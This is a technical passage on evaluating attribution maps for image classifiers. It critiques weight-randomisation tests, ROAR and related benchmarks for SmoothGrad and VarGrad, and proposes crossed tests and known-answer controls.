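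Hedström and colleagues propose a "smooth" version of the weight test, which averages each method's maps over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing the original and randomised networks. On ImageNet, averaging made the two networks' maps much more similar for the gradient and SmoothGrad, but barely changed their similarity for Guided Backpropagation. Much of the gradient's apparent sensitivity to the weights was therefore noise. The results changed steeply as the number of copies grew to 50, then levelled off. SmoothGrad is the plain gradient averaged over noisy copies, so the smooth test of the gradient is also an ordinary test of SmoothGrad with 50 copies.

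*SAM* found a similar effect between two trained networks. As the number of copies rose from 50 to 800, SmoothGrad maps of an ordinary ResNet became more like the plain gradient of a network trained to resist adversarial perturbations. The average SSIM rose to as much as 1.4 times its value without smoothing. *SAM* warns that this could mislead people into thinking the networks are alike. But the attenuation formula suggests that at least the part of the rise that comes from using more copies may reflect something the networks already had in common, which sampling error had hidden.

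Hedström and colleagues' other repair, the "efficient" test, doesn't compare maps pixel by pixel at all. It sorts each map's values into bins, computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, and measures the relative increase after randomising the whole network:

(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

The test assumes that a random network should produce a more disorderly map, measured by the entropy of the map's histogram. This comparison doesn't reward noise, but a histogram doesn't record where pixels are. If randomisation moved every bright pixel but kept the same values, the test would show no change. For VarGrad on a linear model, both maps are blank, so both entropies are zero and the result is undefined.

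The repairs also changed how the methods ranked. Guided Backpropagation moved above the gradient and SmoothGrad in the efficient test. Maps of pure random numbers scored lower than in the original test, as they should, but SmoothGrad still ranked below them in some settings. Hedström and colleagues then scored the reliability of each test, with 1 as perfect. Averaged over their 16 combinations of dataset, network and methods, the efficient test scored 0.65, the smooth test 0.62 and the original 0.61. The repaired tests are slightly more reliable on average, but they don't settle which attribution method to use.

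Recent work uses both the old and new versions of the test. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) applies the efficient version to satellite images. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), which builds its maps from random masks, uses the original version and describes a complete change in the map as the desirable outcome. A method that produced random numbers would score perfectly by that standard. However, randomising a single layer left a correlation of 0.92 with the original map, so if each map used fresh masks, sampling error can't have been large.

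### A crossed test

The remedy for the faults above is to change the model and the noise separately and compare the effects. The procedure below is a proposal, not an established benchmark, though part of it has a precedent. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) computed each intact network's attributions twice, to measure sampling variation, before comparing them with those of a randomised network.

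Choose a set of images, a class score, a noise level σ and a number of copies n. The margin is a better score than the logit if the question is about a decision. Keep the same classes throughout, even though the randomised network will prefer others. Compute a first map for each image, then three rank correlations with it:

- **(a) New seed.** Keep the network and σ, and draw new noise.
- **(b) New noise distribution.** Keep the network, draw new noise, and halve or double σ. Separately, try uniform or Laplace noise with the original standard deviation.
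- **(c) New weights.** Randomise the network and reuse the noise draws from the first map. Repeat with several random networks.

The attenuation formula uses both values of r, so (a) should also be run on the randomised networks. If (a) is low, n should be increased before interpreting (b) or (c). In the invented SmoothGrad example, raising (a) to 0.9 would take 180 copies.

For SmoothGrad, (a) should use signed values. Sampling errors are larger for pixels whose gradients vary more, so absolute values can agree across seeds even if the signs are random. If the errors are normally distributed and three times as large in one half of the pixels as in the other, two maps that contain only error correlate at about 0.26 in absolute value.

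The numbers in this table are invented to show the main patterns:

| Map | (a) New seed | (b) New σ | (c) New weights | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | Depends on the weights, hardly on the noise |
| Q | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.03 | Mostly sampling error |
| R | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.10 | Depends on the weights and on σ |
| T | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | The image or the architecture determines it |
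| U | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.90 | The image and the noise determine it |

The usual weight test uses only (c) and would rank Q first. Q's low value on (c) is uninformative because its map doesn't match itself even when recomputed.

Map R isn't necessarily faulty, because a wide blur and a narrow one can give different but correct descriptions of a curved score. Anyone who publishes such a map should state σ and explain why it suits the question.

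Map U comes closest to reflecting the noise instead of the model. We should expect this from an output variance map if pixels get very different amounts of noise, because differences in noise can then outweigh differences in the network's response.

*SAM* compared SmoothGrad maps made at a noise level of σ = 0.2 with maps made at 0.1 and 0.3. The average rank correlation between the maps was 2.5 times as high for an adversarially trained GoogLeNet as for an ordinary one. However, the ordinary network's maps also shifted when only the number of noisy copies changed, so part of the difference attributed to σ may have been sampling error.

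Before rejecting map T, we also need to check that randomisation changed the network's function, since Binder and colleagues showed that randomising some layers can leave it much as it was. Reusing the noise in (c) means this check takes little extra computation, because both networks have already scored the same noisy copies and we only need to correlate their scores. For two linear scores, this correlation equals the cosine of the angle between their SmoothGrad maps. If the scores correlate at 0.9, similar maps are correct. If the scores are unrelated but the maps still agree, the maps fail to show a difference that they should.

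A high (c) can also come from the method's formula. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* found that maps from Integrated Gradients and from gradient times input still had a correlation of about 0.5 with the original maps after complete randomisation. Both methods multiply by the input, so some of that similarity is probably the floor that Sundararajan and Taly measured. Comparing the maps of two independent random networks gives a floor for any method, and a trained network's (c) should be judged against this floor as well as against zero.

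### Controls with a known answer

Some models are simple enough that algebra gives the correct map in advance. Running the method on them tests the software and the method together, and a wrong result often points to the cause. The values below are for x = (1, 1, 1) and σ = 0.5 with enough copies. The last three rows use the running example, where class A has the logit 2x₁ + x₂² and class B has a constant logit of 1.5.

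| Control | SmoothGrad | VarGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear logit 3x₁ + x₂ | (3, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (9, 1, 0) |
| Running example, with x₃ unused | (2, 2, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (4, 5, 0) |
| x₃² added to every logit, map of A's logit | (2, 2, 2) | (0, 1, 1) | (4, 5, 5) |
| x₃² added to every logit, map of A's margin | (2, 2, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (4, 5, 0) |

The linear model has the same gradient at every noisy copy, so the first row must hold for any seed, any σ and even just two copies. If a function called SmoothGrad returns (9, 1, 0), it is squaring the gradients. If VarGrad returns values in the ratio 9 : 1 : 0 instead of zeros, the software has probably taken the gradient of a two-class probability instead of the logit. Other nonzero values may mean that the code picks the winning class again for each noisy copy and so mixes gradients of different classes. Leaving on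 dropout, which switches off random units during training, has a similar effect in a network built to be linear. Tiny values, some of them negative, are usually rounding errors from subtracting two nearly equal numbers.

The linear model can also be used to check the randomisation test itself. VarGrad's map for this model is blank whatever the weights, so VarGrad should fail the test. With SSIM it fails completely, because two blank maps have a similarity of exactly 1. With rank correlation the result is undefined, because every pixel ties. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* also had undefined correlations from constant maps, and left those points out of its plots with a note. Software that skips undefined values without warning when it computes an average would discard exactly the cases in which VarGrad fails.

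**The unused feature.** The model in the running example doesn't use x₃, so all three statistics must be exactly zero for it, whatever the number of copies. A trained network might learn a chance pattern in a feature unrelated to the label, so the test has to disconnect the feature by construction. For images, one can multiply a strip of pixels by zero before the first layer. Nonzero values in the strip could come from blurring or resizing the finished map, from adding noise to the weights, or from estimating the map from scores instead of gradients. Zeros in the strip don't prove that the map is useful, because VarGrad is also zero for x₁, which affects the score linearly. The test should therefore always include a feature like x₁ for comparison.

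**The same function in every logit.** Adding x₃² to both logits changes no probability or decision. It changes A's logit, so all three maps of that logit must change by the amounts in the table. If they don't, the software isn't using the logit. Maps of the margin must stay the same. If the SmoothGrad margin map gives x₃ a value that varies from run to run, the usual cause is subtracting two class maps made with different noise draws. With 50 copies, that error is typically about 0.2. Adding 5x₃ instead of x₃² wouldn't reveal the mistake, because its gradient is constant and so has no sampling error.

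A shared function of this kind also affects a test in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, which uses SSIM to compare the maps for the correct class and for another class. The test treats similar maps as a bad sign. But if x₃² dominates every logit, the maps will look alike and still describe the logits correctly. Repeating the comparison with margins would show whether the shared function made the maps similar.

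### Planted evidence

These controls are much simpler than an image classifier. For a test closer to real use, researchers can train a network on images in which they have chosen where to put the evidence.

Yona and Greenfeld tested the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation on two networks trained for different tasks on the same images, which were MNIST digits with a rectangle, a circle or nothing added. One network learned to identify the added shape and the other to identify the digit, and both reached 99% accuracy. Both methods' maps highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. The maps also looked different from those of a random network.

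A harder version used two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. The maps again concentrated on the relevant half, whereas those of a random network and of a network not yet trained on the task covered both. Accuracy was about 77%, so it is less certain that the network always relied on the intended photograph. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation both did well on these tasks, so Yona and Greenfeld saw no reason to prefer the gradient based on the randomisation test.

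In a planted test of NoiseGrad, Bykov and colleagues pasted digits onto random backgrounds. SmoothGrad, which they also tested, located the digit better than the plain gradient did. But a map could do well on this test by highlighting anything shaped like a digit, since the digit is the right answer in every image.

The two-task design closes this loophole, because no single map of a picture can be right for both networks. It could also improve step (c) of the crossed test, which could compare the network that classifies the shape with the network that classifies the digit, rather than a trained network with a random one. These two networks have the same architecture, and both perform a useful task, unlike the random network. With enough noisy copies, a SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad map that depends on the model's evidence should move from the shape to the digit when the network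 changes. If only the VarGrad map stayed faint on the right object, the likely reason would be that the network responds to that object almost linearly. Adding a curved function of the same pixels to the score would test that explanation.

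## Tests that remove features and retrain

Ordinary photographs have no deliberately planted features, so nobody knows which pixels a network relies on. Researchers often test an attribution map by deleting the pixels it ranks highest and measuring how much worse the network performs. The main experimental evidence for VarGrad comes from a version of this test in which researchers train a new network after the deletion.

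### Lost information and unfamiliar images

Deleting pixels can lower a network's accuracy both because it removes information and because it produces an image unlike any the network saw in training. Hooker and colleagues measured the second effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% on the clean photographs to 0.5% on the altered ones. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information had therefore survived, probably because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

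Without retraining, a map of random numbers can score better than a real attribution map. In *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) ran the Deletion test, where lower scores are better, on 15 combinations of dataset and network. The random map averaged 0.302 and Grad-CAM averaged 0.310. The random map should always have come last, but it did so in only two of the 15 combinations.

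### ROAR and its results

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a network and compute an attribution map for every training image and every test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour. Do this separately for 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels.
3. Train a new network, starting from random weights, on the altered training images.
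4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

A lower accuracy counts as a better ranking, because the ranking has found pixels that a new network can't do without.

The ROAR experiments evaluated 18 attribution methods with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird photographs) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes). Three of the methods were the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. Most of the rest applied SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad to one of those three, using 15 noisy copies of each image. Two controls ignored the network: a random order and a Sobel filter, which detects edges. A companion test kept the top pixels and removed the others. Together, the two tests required 540 altered datasets and 2,700 training runs.

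These are the accuracies, in per cent, for the noise-based versions of the plain gradient and for the controls. On intact photographs, the networks scored 66.65% on Birdsnap and 84.54% on Food 101.

| Ranking | Birdsnap, top 90% removed | Birdsnap, only top 10% kept | Food 101, top 90% removed | Food 101, only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.1 | 37.2 | 68.4 | 68.1 |
| Edge filter | 44.3 | 44.8 | 69.6 | 69.1 |
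| Plain gradient | 56.1 | 57.5 | 78.4 | 78.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0 | 64.6 | 83.1 | 83.3 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.4 | 55.3 | 8.3 | 73.1 |
| VarGrad | 9.2 | 55.0 | 15.7 | 74.2 |

With 90% of the pixels removed, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which are closely related statistics, lowered accuracy far more than random removal did, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad lowered it less. The pattern was the same on ImageNet, where accuracy was 63.5% for random removal and 66.8% for the plain gradient, but 11.1% for SmoothGrad-Squared and 10.4% for VarGrad. Accuracy varied little across the five training runs, so chance can't explain gaps this large.

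A map of unrelated random numbers would do about as well as a random ordering of pixels, but SmoothGrad did worse. Removing the 90% of pixels that it ranked highest barely affected accuracy, so it must have consistently ranked useful pixels in the bottom 10%.

The sign of the gradient is the likely reason. Ranking by signed values puts large positive gradients at the top, small ones in the middle, and large negative ones at the bottom. Removing the top 90% therefore leaves the pixels with the most negative gradients, which may matter as much as those with the most positive. The companion test supports this. On Birdsnap, accuracy was 64.6% with only the top tenth of SmoothGrad's ranking and 65.0% with only the bottom tenth.

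Sampling error could produce the same pattern, because it is largest where VarGrad is largest and is equally likely to be positive or negative. If it makes up most of a SmoothGrad map averaged over 15 noisy copies, the pixels ranked in the top tenth and those in the bottom tenth will both mostly have high VarGrad values.

Hooker and colleagues also squared single maps without adding noise. The squared maps did slightly better than the random order, so removing the sign explains only part of VarGrad's lead. Averaging may explain more of it. If a pixel's gradient varies normally around zero, a single squared gradient estimates the mean square with a relative error of about 141%, compared with 37% for an average of 15 squared gradients. The table has no row for a SmoothGrad map squared after averaging, which would have helped separate the two effects.

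### From lower accuracy to an explanation

Concluding that VarGrad finds the pixels the original network used requires two further assumptions: that the original network used the pixels whose removal lowers a new network's accuracy, and that VarGrad found those pixels because its map reflects the original network.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network isn't the one the map was meant to explain. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. They concede that ROAR can fail for a model that uses a few features and ignores the rest. Suppose two features are exact copies of each other and a model uses only the first. Removing the first feature doesn't lower a retrained model's accuracy, because the model can learn to use the second instead.

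Their validation experiment shows the same gap between the two models, although they count it as a success for ROAR. They generated data with 16 features. Every feature contained part of a shared disturbance and a little noise of its own, and four also contained the signal that determined the label. They removed the 12 features without signal first, which they treated as the worst possible order. The accuracy of a least-squares model fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held up until they began removing the four signal features.

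Yet the original model does use those 12 features. They reveal the size of the disturbance, which the model can then subtract from the features that contain the signal. Solving for the least-squares weights confirms this. Write aⱼ for feature j's share of the signal and dⱼ for its share of the disturbance. For a feature with aⱼ = 0, the weight is proportional to

−dⱼ · (a·d) / (‖d‖² + 0.01)

This is zero only if dⱼ or a·d (the sum of the products aₖdₖ over all features) is zero. Neither happens by chance here, because the numbers were drawn from a normal distribution. A retrained model can do without the 12 features because it can cancel most of the disturbance by comparing the four signal features with each other. Retraining therefore correctly showed that the data still contained the label, but the drop without retraining was more informative about the original model.

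Results for Guided Backpropagation, whose maps hardly changed in the weight-randomisation tests, cast doubt on the second assumption. On Birdsnap, VarGrad applied to Guided Backpropagation got the best ROAR score, with the retrained model's accuracy falling to 5.2% after 90% removal. After 30% removal, accuracy was 24.1%, compared with 37.0% for VarGrad applied to the plain gradient. A method can apparently do very well on ROAR without depending much on what the network's upper layers have learned.

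VarGrad looks weaker in the companion test, which keeps the top-ranked pixels. On Birdsnap and Food 101, keeping its top tenth of pixels gave much higher accuracy than keeping a random tenth, so the ranking does find useful pixels. But the plain gradient's top tenth gave higher accuracy than VarGrad's, and SmoothGrad's gave the highest of the three. On ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared's top tenth gave 63.25% accuracy, slightly less than the 63.60% from a random tenth. Hooker and colleagues set this test aside because most methods scored within a similar range. On Birdsnap, though, the methods' accuracies with a tenth of the pixels kept ranged from 48% to 65%.

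These results make sense if VarGrad's top pixels form compact areas. A network can fill in scattered gaps from neighbouring pixels, but removing a compact area deletes those neighbours too. Keeping only a tenth of the pixels also shows fewer parts of the image when they are clustered than when they are scattered. In Hooker and colleagues' example images, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared appeared to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread more widely.

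### A better score with less information

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) examines whether ROAR gives attributions higher scores just for having such shapes. Seo also led the 2018 analysis describing VarGrad as independent of the gradient.

They begin with a two-pixel counterexample. Each pixel is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is the value of the first pixel. The attribution map is equally likely to mark the first or the second pixel as more important, depending on the model and the method.

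ROAR removes the pixel with the higher value. If that is the first pixel, the label is gone and a retrained classifier can only guess. If it is the second, the label remains and the classifier can be right every time. Its average accuracy is 75%.

Now suppose the first value in the map is replaced by the sum of the two values, and the second by slightly less than that sum. The original values are always 2 and 1 in some order, so the new values are always 3 and a little under 3. The new map is the same for every model and every method, so it contains no information about either. But its ROAR score is better, because ROAR now always removes the first pixel and accuracy drops to 50%.

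The example proves that a ROAR score can improve while a map loses all its information about the model, but it doesn't show that this is common. The replacement improves the score because it happens to favour the pixel that determines the label, and it would have made the score worse if the second pixel had determined the label.

For real images, Song and colleagues rely on the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. It implies that processing a map without using the model can't increase the information the map contains about the model. If such processing improves a ROAR score, the improvement can't be due to extra information about the model.

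An improvement could still be legitimate, because a ranking can become more accurate without containing more information. Reversing a map's ranking preserves all its information but turns the best ranking into the worst. Blurring a map can also average out the sampling error that comes from using few noisy copies, and Song and colleagues, like Hooker and colleagues, used only 15. Song and colleagues conclude only that a better ROAR score is not, by itself, evidence that a map contains more information about the model.

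### Blocks, blurred maps and rough masks

Comparing two random masks avoids this complication, because neither mask involves a network. One removes random single pixels, and the other removes one random rectangle of the same total area. Song and colleagues applied both to CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. The table shows their accuracies, in per cent, beside Hooker and colleagues' results for random pixels and VarGrad on Birdsnap.

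| Pixels removed | CUB-200, random pixels | CUB-200, one random block | Birdsnap, random pixels | Birdsnap, VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6 | 65.9 | 60.1 | 41.7 |
| 30% | 72.7 | 43.8 | 55.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 71.0 | 28.2 | 51.1 | 33.2 |
| 70% | 67.7 | 17.1 | 46.5 | 24.8 |
| 90% | 62.0 | 5.3 | 38.1 | 9.2 |

After removing half the pixels and retraining, accuracy was 71% when the removed pixels were chosen at random and 28% when they formed a random block. By ROAR's standard, the block is an excellent explanation, even though it doesn't depend on any model.

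The two datasets aren't directly comparable, and Song and colleagues started their CUB-200 networks from ImageNet-trained weights rather than from random weights. Even so, from 30% upwards, the random block beats random pixels by more than VarGrad does, so shape alone could account for a lead as large as VarGrad's. At 10%, the block leads by 10 points and VarGrad by 18, which suggests that, at least on bird photographs, the position of the pixels VarGrad picks matters as well as the shape they form. But on Food 101, VarGrad's lead at 10% was only about one point.

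Hooker and colleagues' controls can't separate the effect of where pixels are removed from the effect of the shape they form. Random pixels are scattered and an edge filter marks thin lines, so neither control removes the kind of compact area that VarGrad seems to remove.

Song and colleagues then altered real attribution maps with either a slight Gaussian blur, with a standard deviation of one pixel, or max-pooling, which gives each pixel the highest value in the 3 by 3 square around it. Both change the map but not the photograph. The researchers tried them on nine kinds of map, including baselines that don't use the model, with three datasets and with 10, 30 and 50% of the pixels removed. That makes 81 comparisons, each based on averages over five training runs.

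Blurring the map improved the ROAR score in 76 of the 81 comparisons and max-pooling improved it in 74, though Song and colleagues note that some differences were small. The effect was strongest on CUB-200. Grad-CAM was the clear exception, with inconclusive results on every dataset. Its maps come from a late, low-resolution layer, so they are already smooth and a little extra blur hardly changes them.

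They measured how scattered a mask is by its total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A removed block of 10 by 10 pixels has 40 places where a removed pixel touches a kept one, while a hundred isolated removed pixels have 400. Across nine combinations of dataset and removal rate, a linear fit on the unprocessed maps' total variation alone accounted for 82 to 95% of the variance in ROAR accuracy between methods (R² of 0.82 to 0.95).

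Each fit covers fewer than a dozen methods, and a strong correlation doesn't show that roughness is the cause. Objects are compact, so a map that correctly highlights the object will also have a smooth mask. The blurring experiment is better evidence of cause because it changes a map's smoothness without using any information from the network.

### What ROAR supports about VarGrad

These experiments included VarGrad, but Song and colleagues give no separate figure for its roughness or accuracy in their text or tables. VarGrad accounts for nine of the 81 comparisons, and blurring failed to help in only five overall, so it must have helped VarGrad in at least four of the nine. It probably helped in most of them, since Grad-CAM was the method that stood out as an exception. The fits on unprocessed maps also included VarGrad, and with R² values this high, no method can have been far from the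 line in most of those fits.

The size of VarGrad's lead over SmoothGrad on ROAR doesn't measure how much better it explains the network, because the lead also reflects the loss of the sign, the lower sampling error and the shape of the masks. VarGrad's maps could still be correct. A network may well recognise a bird by the whole bird, and a compact map of the bird would then be correct and also score well on ROAR.

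A fairer control would keep the shape and change the position, for example by applying each image's VarGrad mask to a different image. If the original masks still lowered accuracy more, their position must matter. Even then, VarGrad might only have found the object, which it would highlight for any competent network. Comparing masks from two networks trained for different tasks, as in Yona and Greenfeld's experiments, could rule that out.

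### When the mask gives the answer away

A mask can also affect the score by revealing the label. ROAR gives every removed pixel the same colour, so a retrained network can detect which pixels are missing. If an attribution method removes exactly the pixels of a bird, it leaves a bird-shaped hole, and the network may learn to recognise species by their outlines. Accuracy then stays high, so the method scores poorly even though it located the bird exactly.

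ROAD ("remove and debias"), a 2022 variant, changes the removal procedure to reduce this leak. When Song and colleagues repeated their experiment with ROAD, blurring the map improved the score in 78 of the 81 comparisons, and max-pooling improved it in 76. So smooth masks scored better at least as consistently as under ROAR.

Hiding the outline of a removed region doesn't restore the information inside it. Information leaked by the outline raises accuracy after removal, whereas making the mask compact lowers it. Compact masks therefore keep their advantage when the leak is prevented, and may even gain a larger one.

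### VarGrad on other benchmarks

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, looked for the same advantage in LATEC, a much broader benchmark that compares 17 attribution methods on 20 metrics. In an appendix, they applied SmoothGrad and VarGrad to each of the five best methods, which were Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, and three methods related to them or to SHAP.

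Klein and colleagues found no clear improvement in faithfulness (how well a map follows the model's behaviour) or in stability under small changes to the input. SmoothGrad did make the maps of three methods considerably simpler. They present their findings as contradicting Hooker and colleagues, who found large gains from VarGrad with every method they tried.

The results conflict less directly than they seem to, because only Integrated Gradients appears in both comparisons and LATEC's metrics include ROAD but not ROAR. If much of VarGrad's success on ROAR comes from the shape of its masks, that success could easily disappear on metrics that don't reward that shape. The appendix is still evidence against the broader claim that VarGrad reliably improves attribution maps.

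LATEC also shows that a method's ranking depends heavily on the choice of metric. For four methods, including gradient times input, the metrics agreed significantly better than random rankings would in only about 27% of cases. ROAD's rankings correlated negatively with those of the ordinary Deletion test. One reason is that a metric can favour methods that work the way it does. Occlusion, which covers one region of an image at a time, did well on a metric that removes whole regions but worse on those that remove single pixels.

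### Metrics that choose the noise level

Researchers usually choose the noise level σ by eye, but they could use an accurate metric instead. Nieradzik and colleagues tested SmoothGrad at σ = 0.01, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. On the Deletion test 0.5 scored best, while on their own metric 0.01 did.

Their metric alters pixels slightly instead of deleting them. It first changes every pixel by one brightness level out of 255, up or down, in whichever direction increases the network's error. It then undoes these changes in the order given by the attribution map. The faster the probability of the correct class recovers, the better the map scores. The altered images look almost identical to the original. The probability rose or stayed level in 97% of the steps, whereas in the Deletion test it moved in the expected direction in only 65%.

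They conclude that 0.01 is the right choice because the map at that level clearly looks best to them, while the maps at 0.25 and 0.5 contain grid patterns. The choice therefore depends on visual judgement again, and they show the comparison for a single example.

SmoothGrad may also score better with little noise because of how the metric is designed. If every pixel changes by δ, the error rises by roughly δ Σᵢ|gᵢ|, where gᵢ is the gradient of the error at the original image. Restoring pixel i lowers the error by about δ|gᵢ|, so the error falls fastest when pixels are restored in order of the size of their plain gradient, largest first. SmoothGrad approaches the plain gradient as σ shrinks. The approximation isn't exact, since SmoothGrad scored 0.562 on average and the plain gradient 0.544, but they ranked first and second among 16 maps.

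SmoothGrad did worse than random on ROAR but came first on this metric. ROAR erases pixels completely, while this metric barely changes them. Nieradzik and colleagues also built on the PAIR library with its squaring default, so their SmoothGrad could be the squared version.

A σ selected with this metric would suit someone who wants to know about tiny changes in brightness, but not necessarily someone who wants to know what happens if part of the picture disappears. The Deletion test is closer to measuring the effect of removal, but its result of σ = 0.5 is hard to trust because the test also measures how the network reacts to unfamiliar images.

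### Clean maps and faithful maps

In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) measure visible speckle separately from faithfulness. They adapt two methods for estimating the noise in photographs.

One method for estimating noise slides a 3 by 3 filter across the attribution map. The filter's output is zero where values are constant or change steadily, and large where they jump from pixel to pixel. The average of the squared outputs estimates the noise variance. The other method divides the map into patches, finds the patterns they share, and treats the remaining variation as noise. Both scores are the negative logarithm of the estimated variance, so a higher score means less estimated noise.

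They compared several attribution methods on six ImageNet networks. On all six, SmoothGrad's maps were cleaner than those of Integrated Gradients by both measures. But SmoothGrad did worse on all six in the Insertion test, which reveals pixels in order of importance and records how quickly the network's confidence rises. It also did worse on all six when pixels were removed in order of importance. On ResNet101, for example, SmoothGrad had a filter score of 10.1 and Integrated Gradients had 6.6, which corresponds to about 3,500 times less estimated noise for SmoothGrad. But SmoothGrad's Insertion score was only 0.18, compared with 0.40 for Integrated Gradients, where higher is better.

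These insertion and deletion scores show that the cleaner map doesn't always predict the network's behaviour better. They don't prove that SmoothGrad is the less faithful method, because insertion and deletion without retraining have the faults already described. Myana and colleagues warn that low noise doesn't guarantee faithfulness and recommend using their scores only alongside other measures.

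The formula explains that warning. Unless the maps are first put on a common scale, dividing every value in a map by 10 raises the score by 2 without changing the ranking of the pixels. A map with the same value everywhere, such as VarGrad's map of a linear model, has an estimated noise of zero, so its score is infinitely high.
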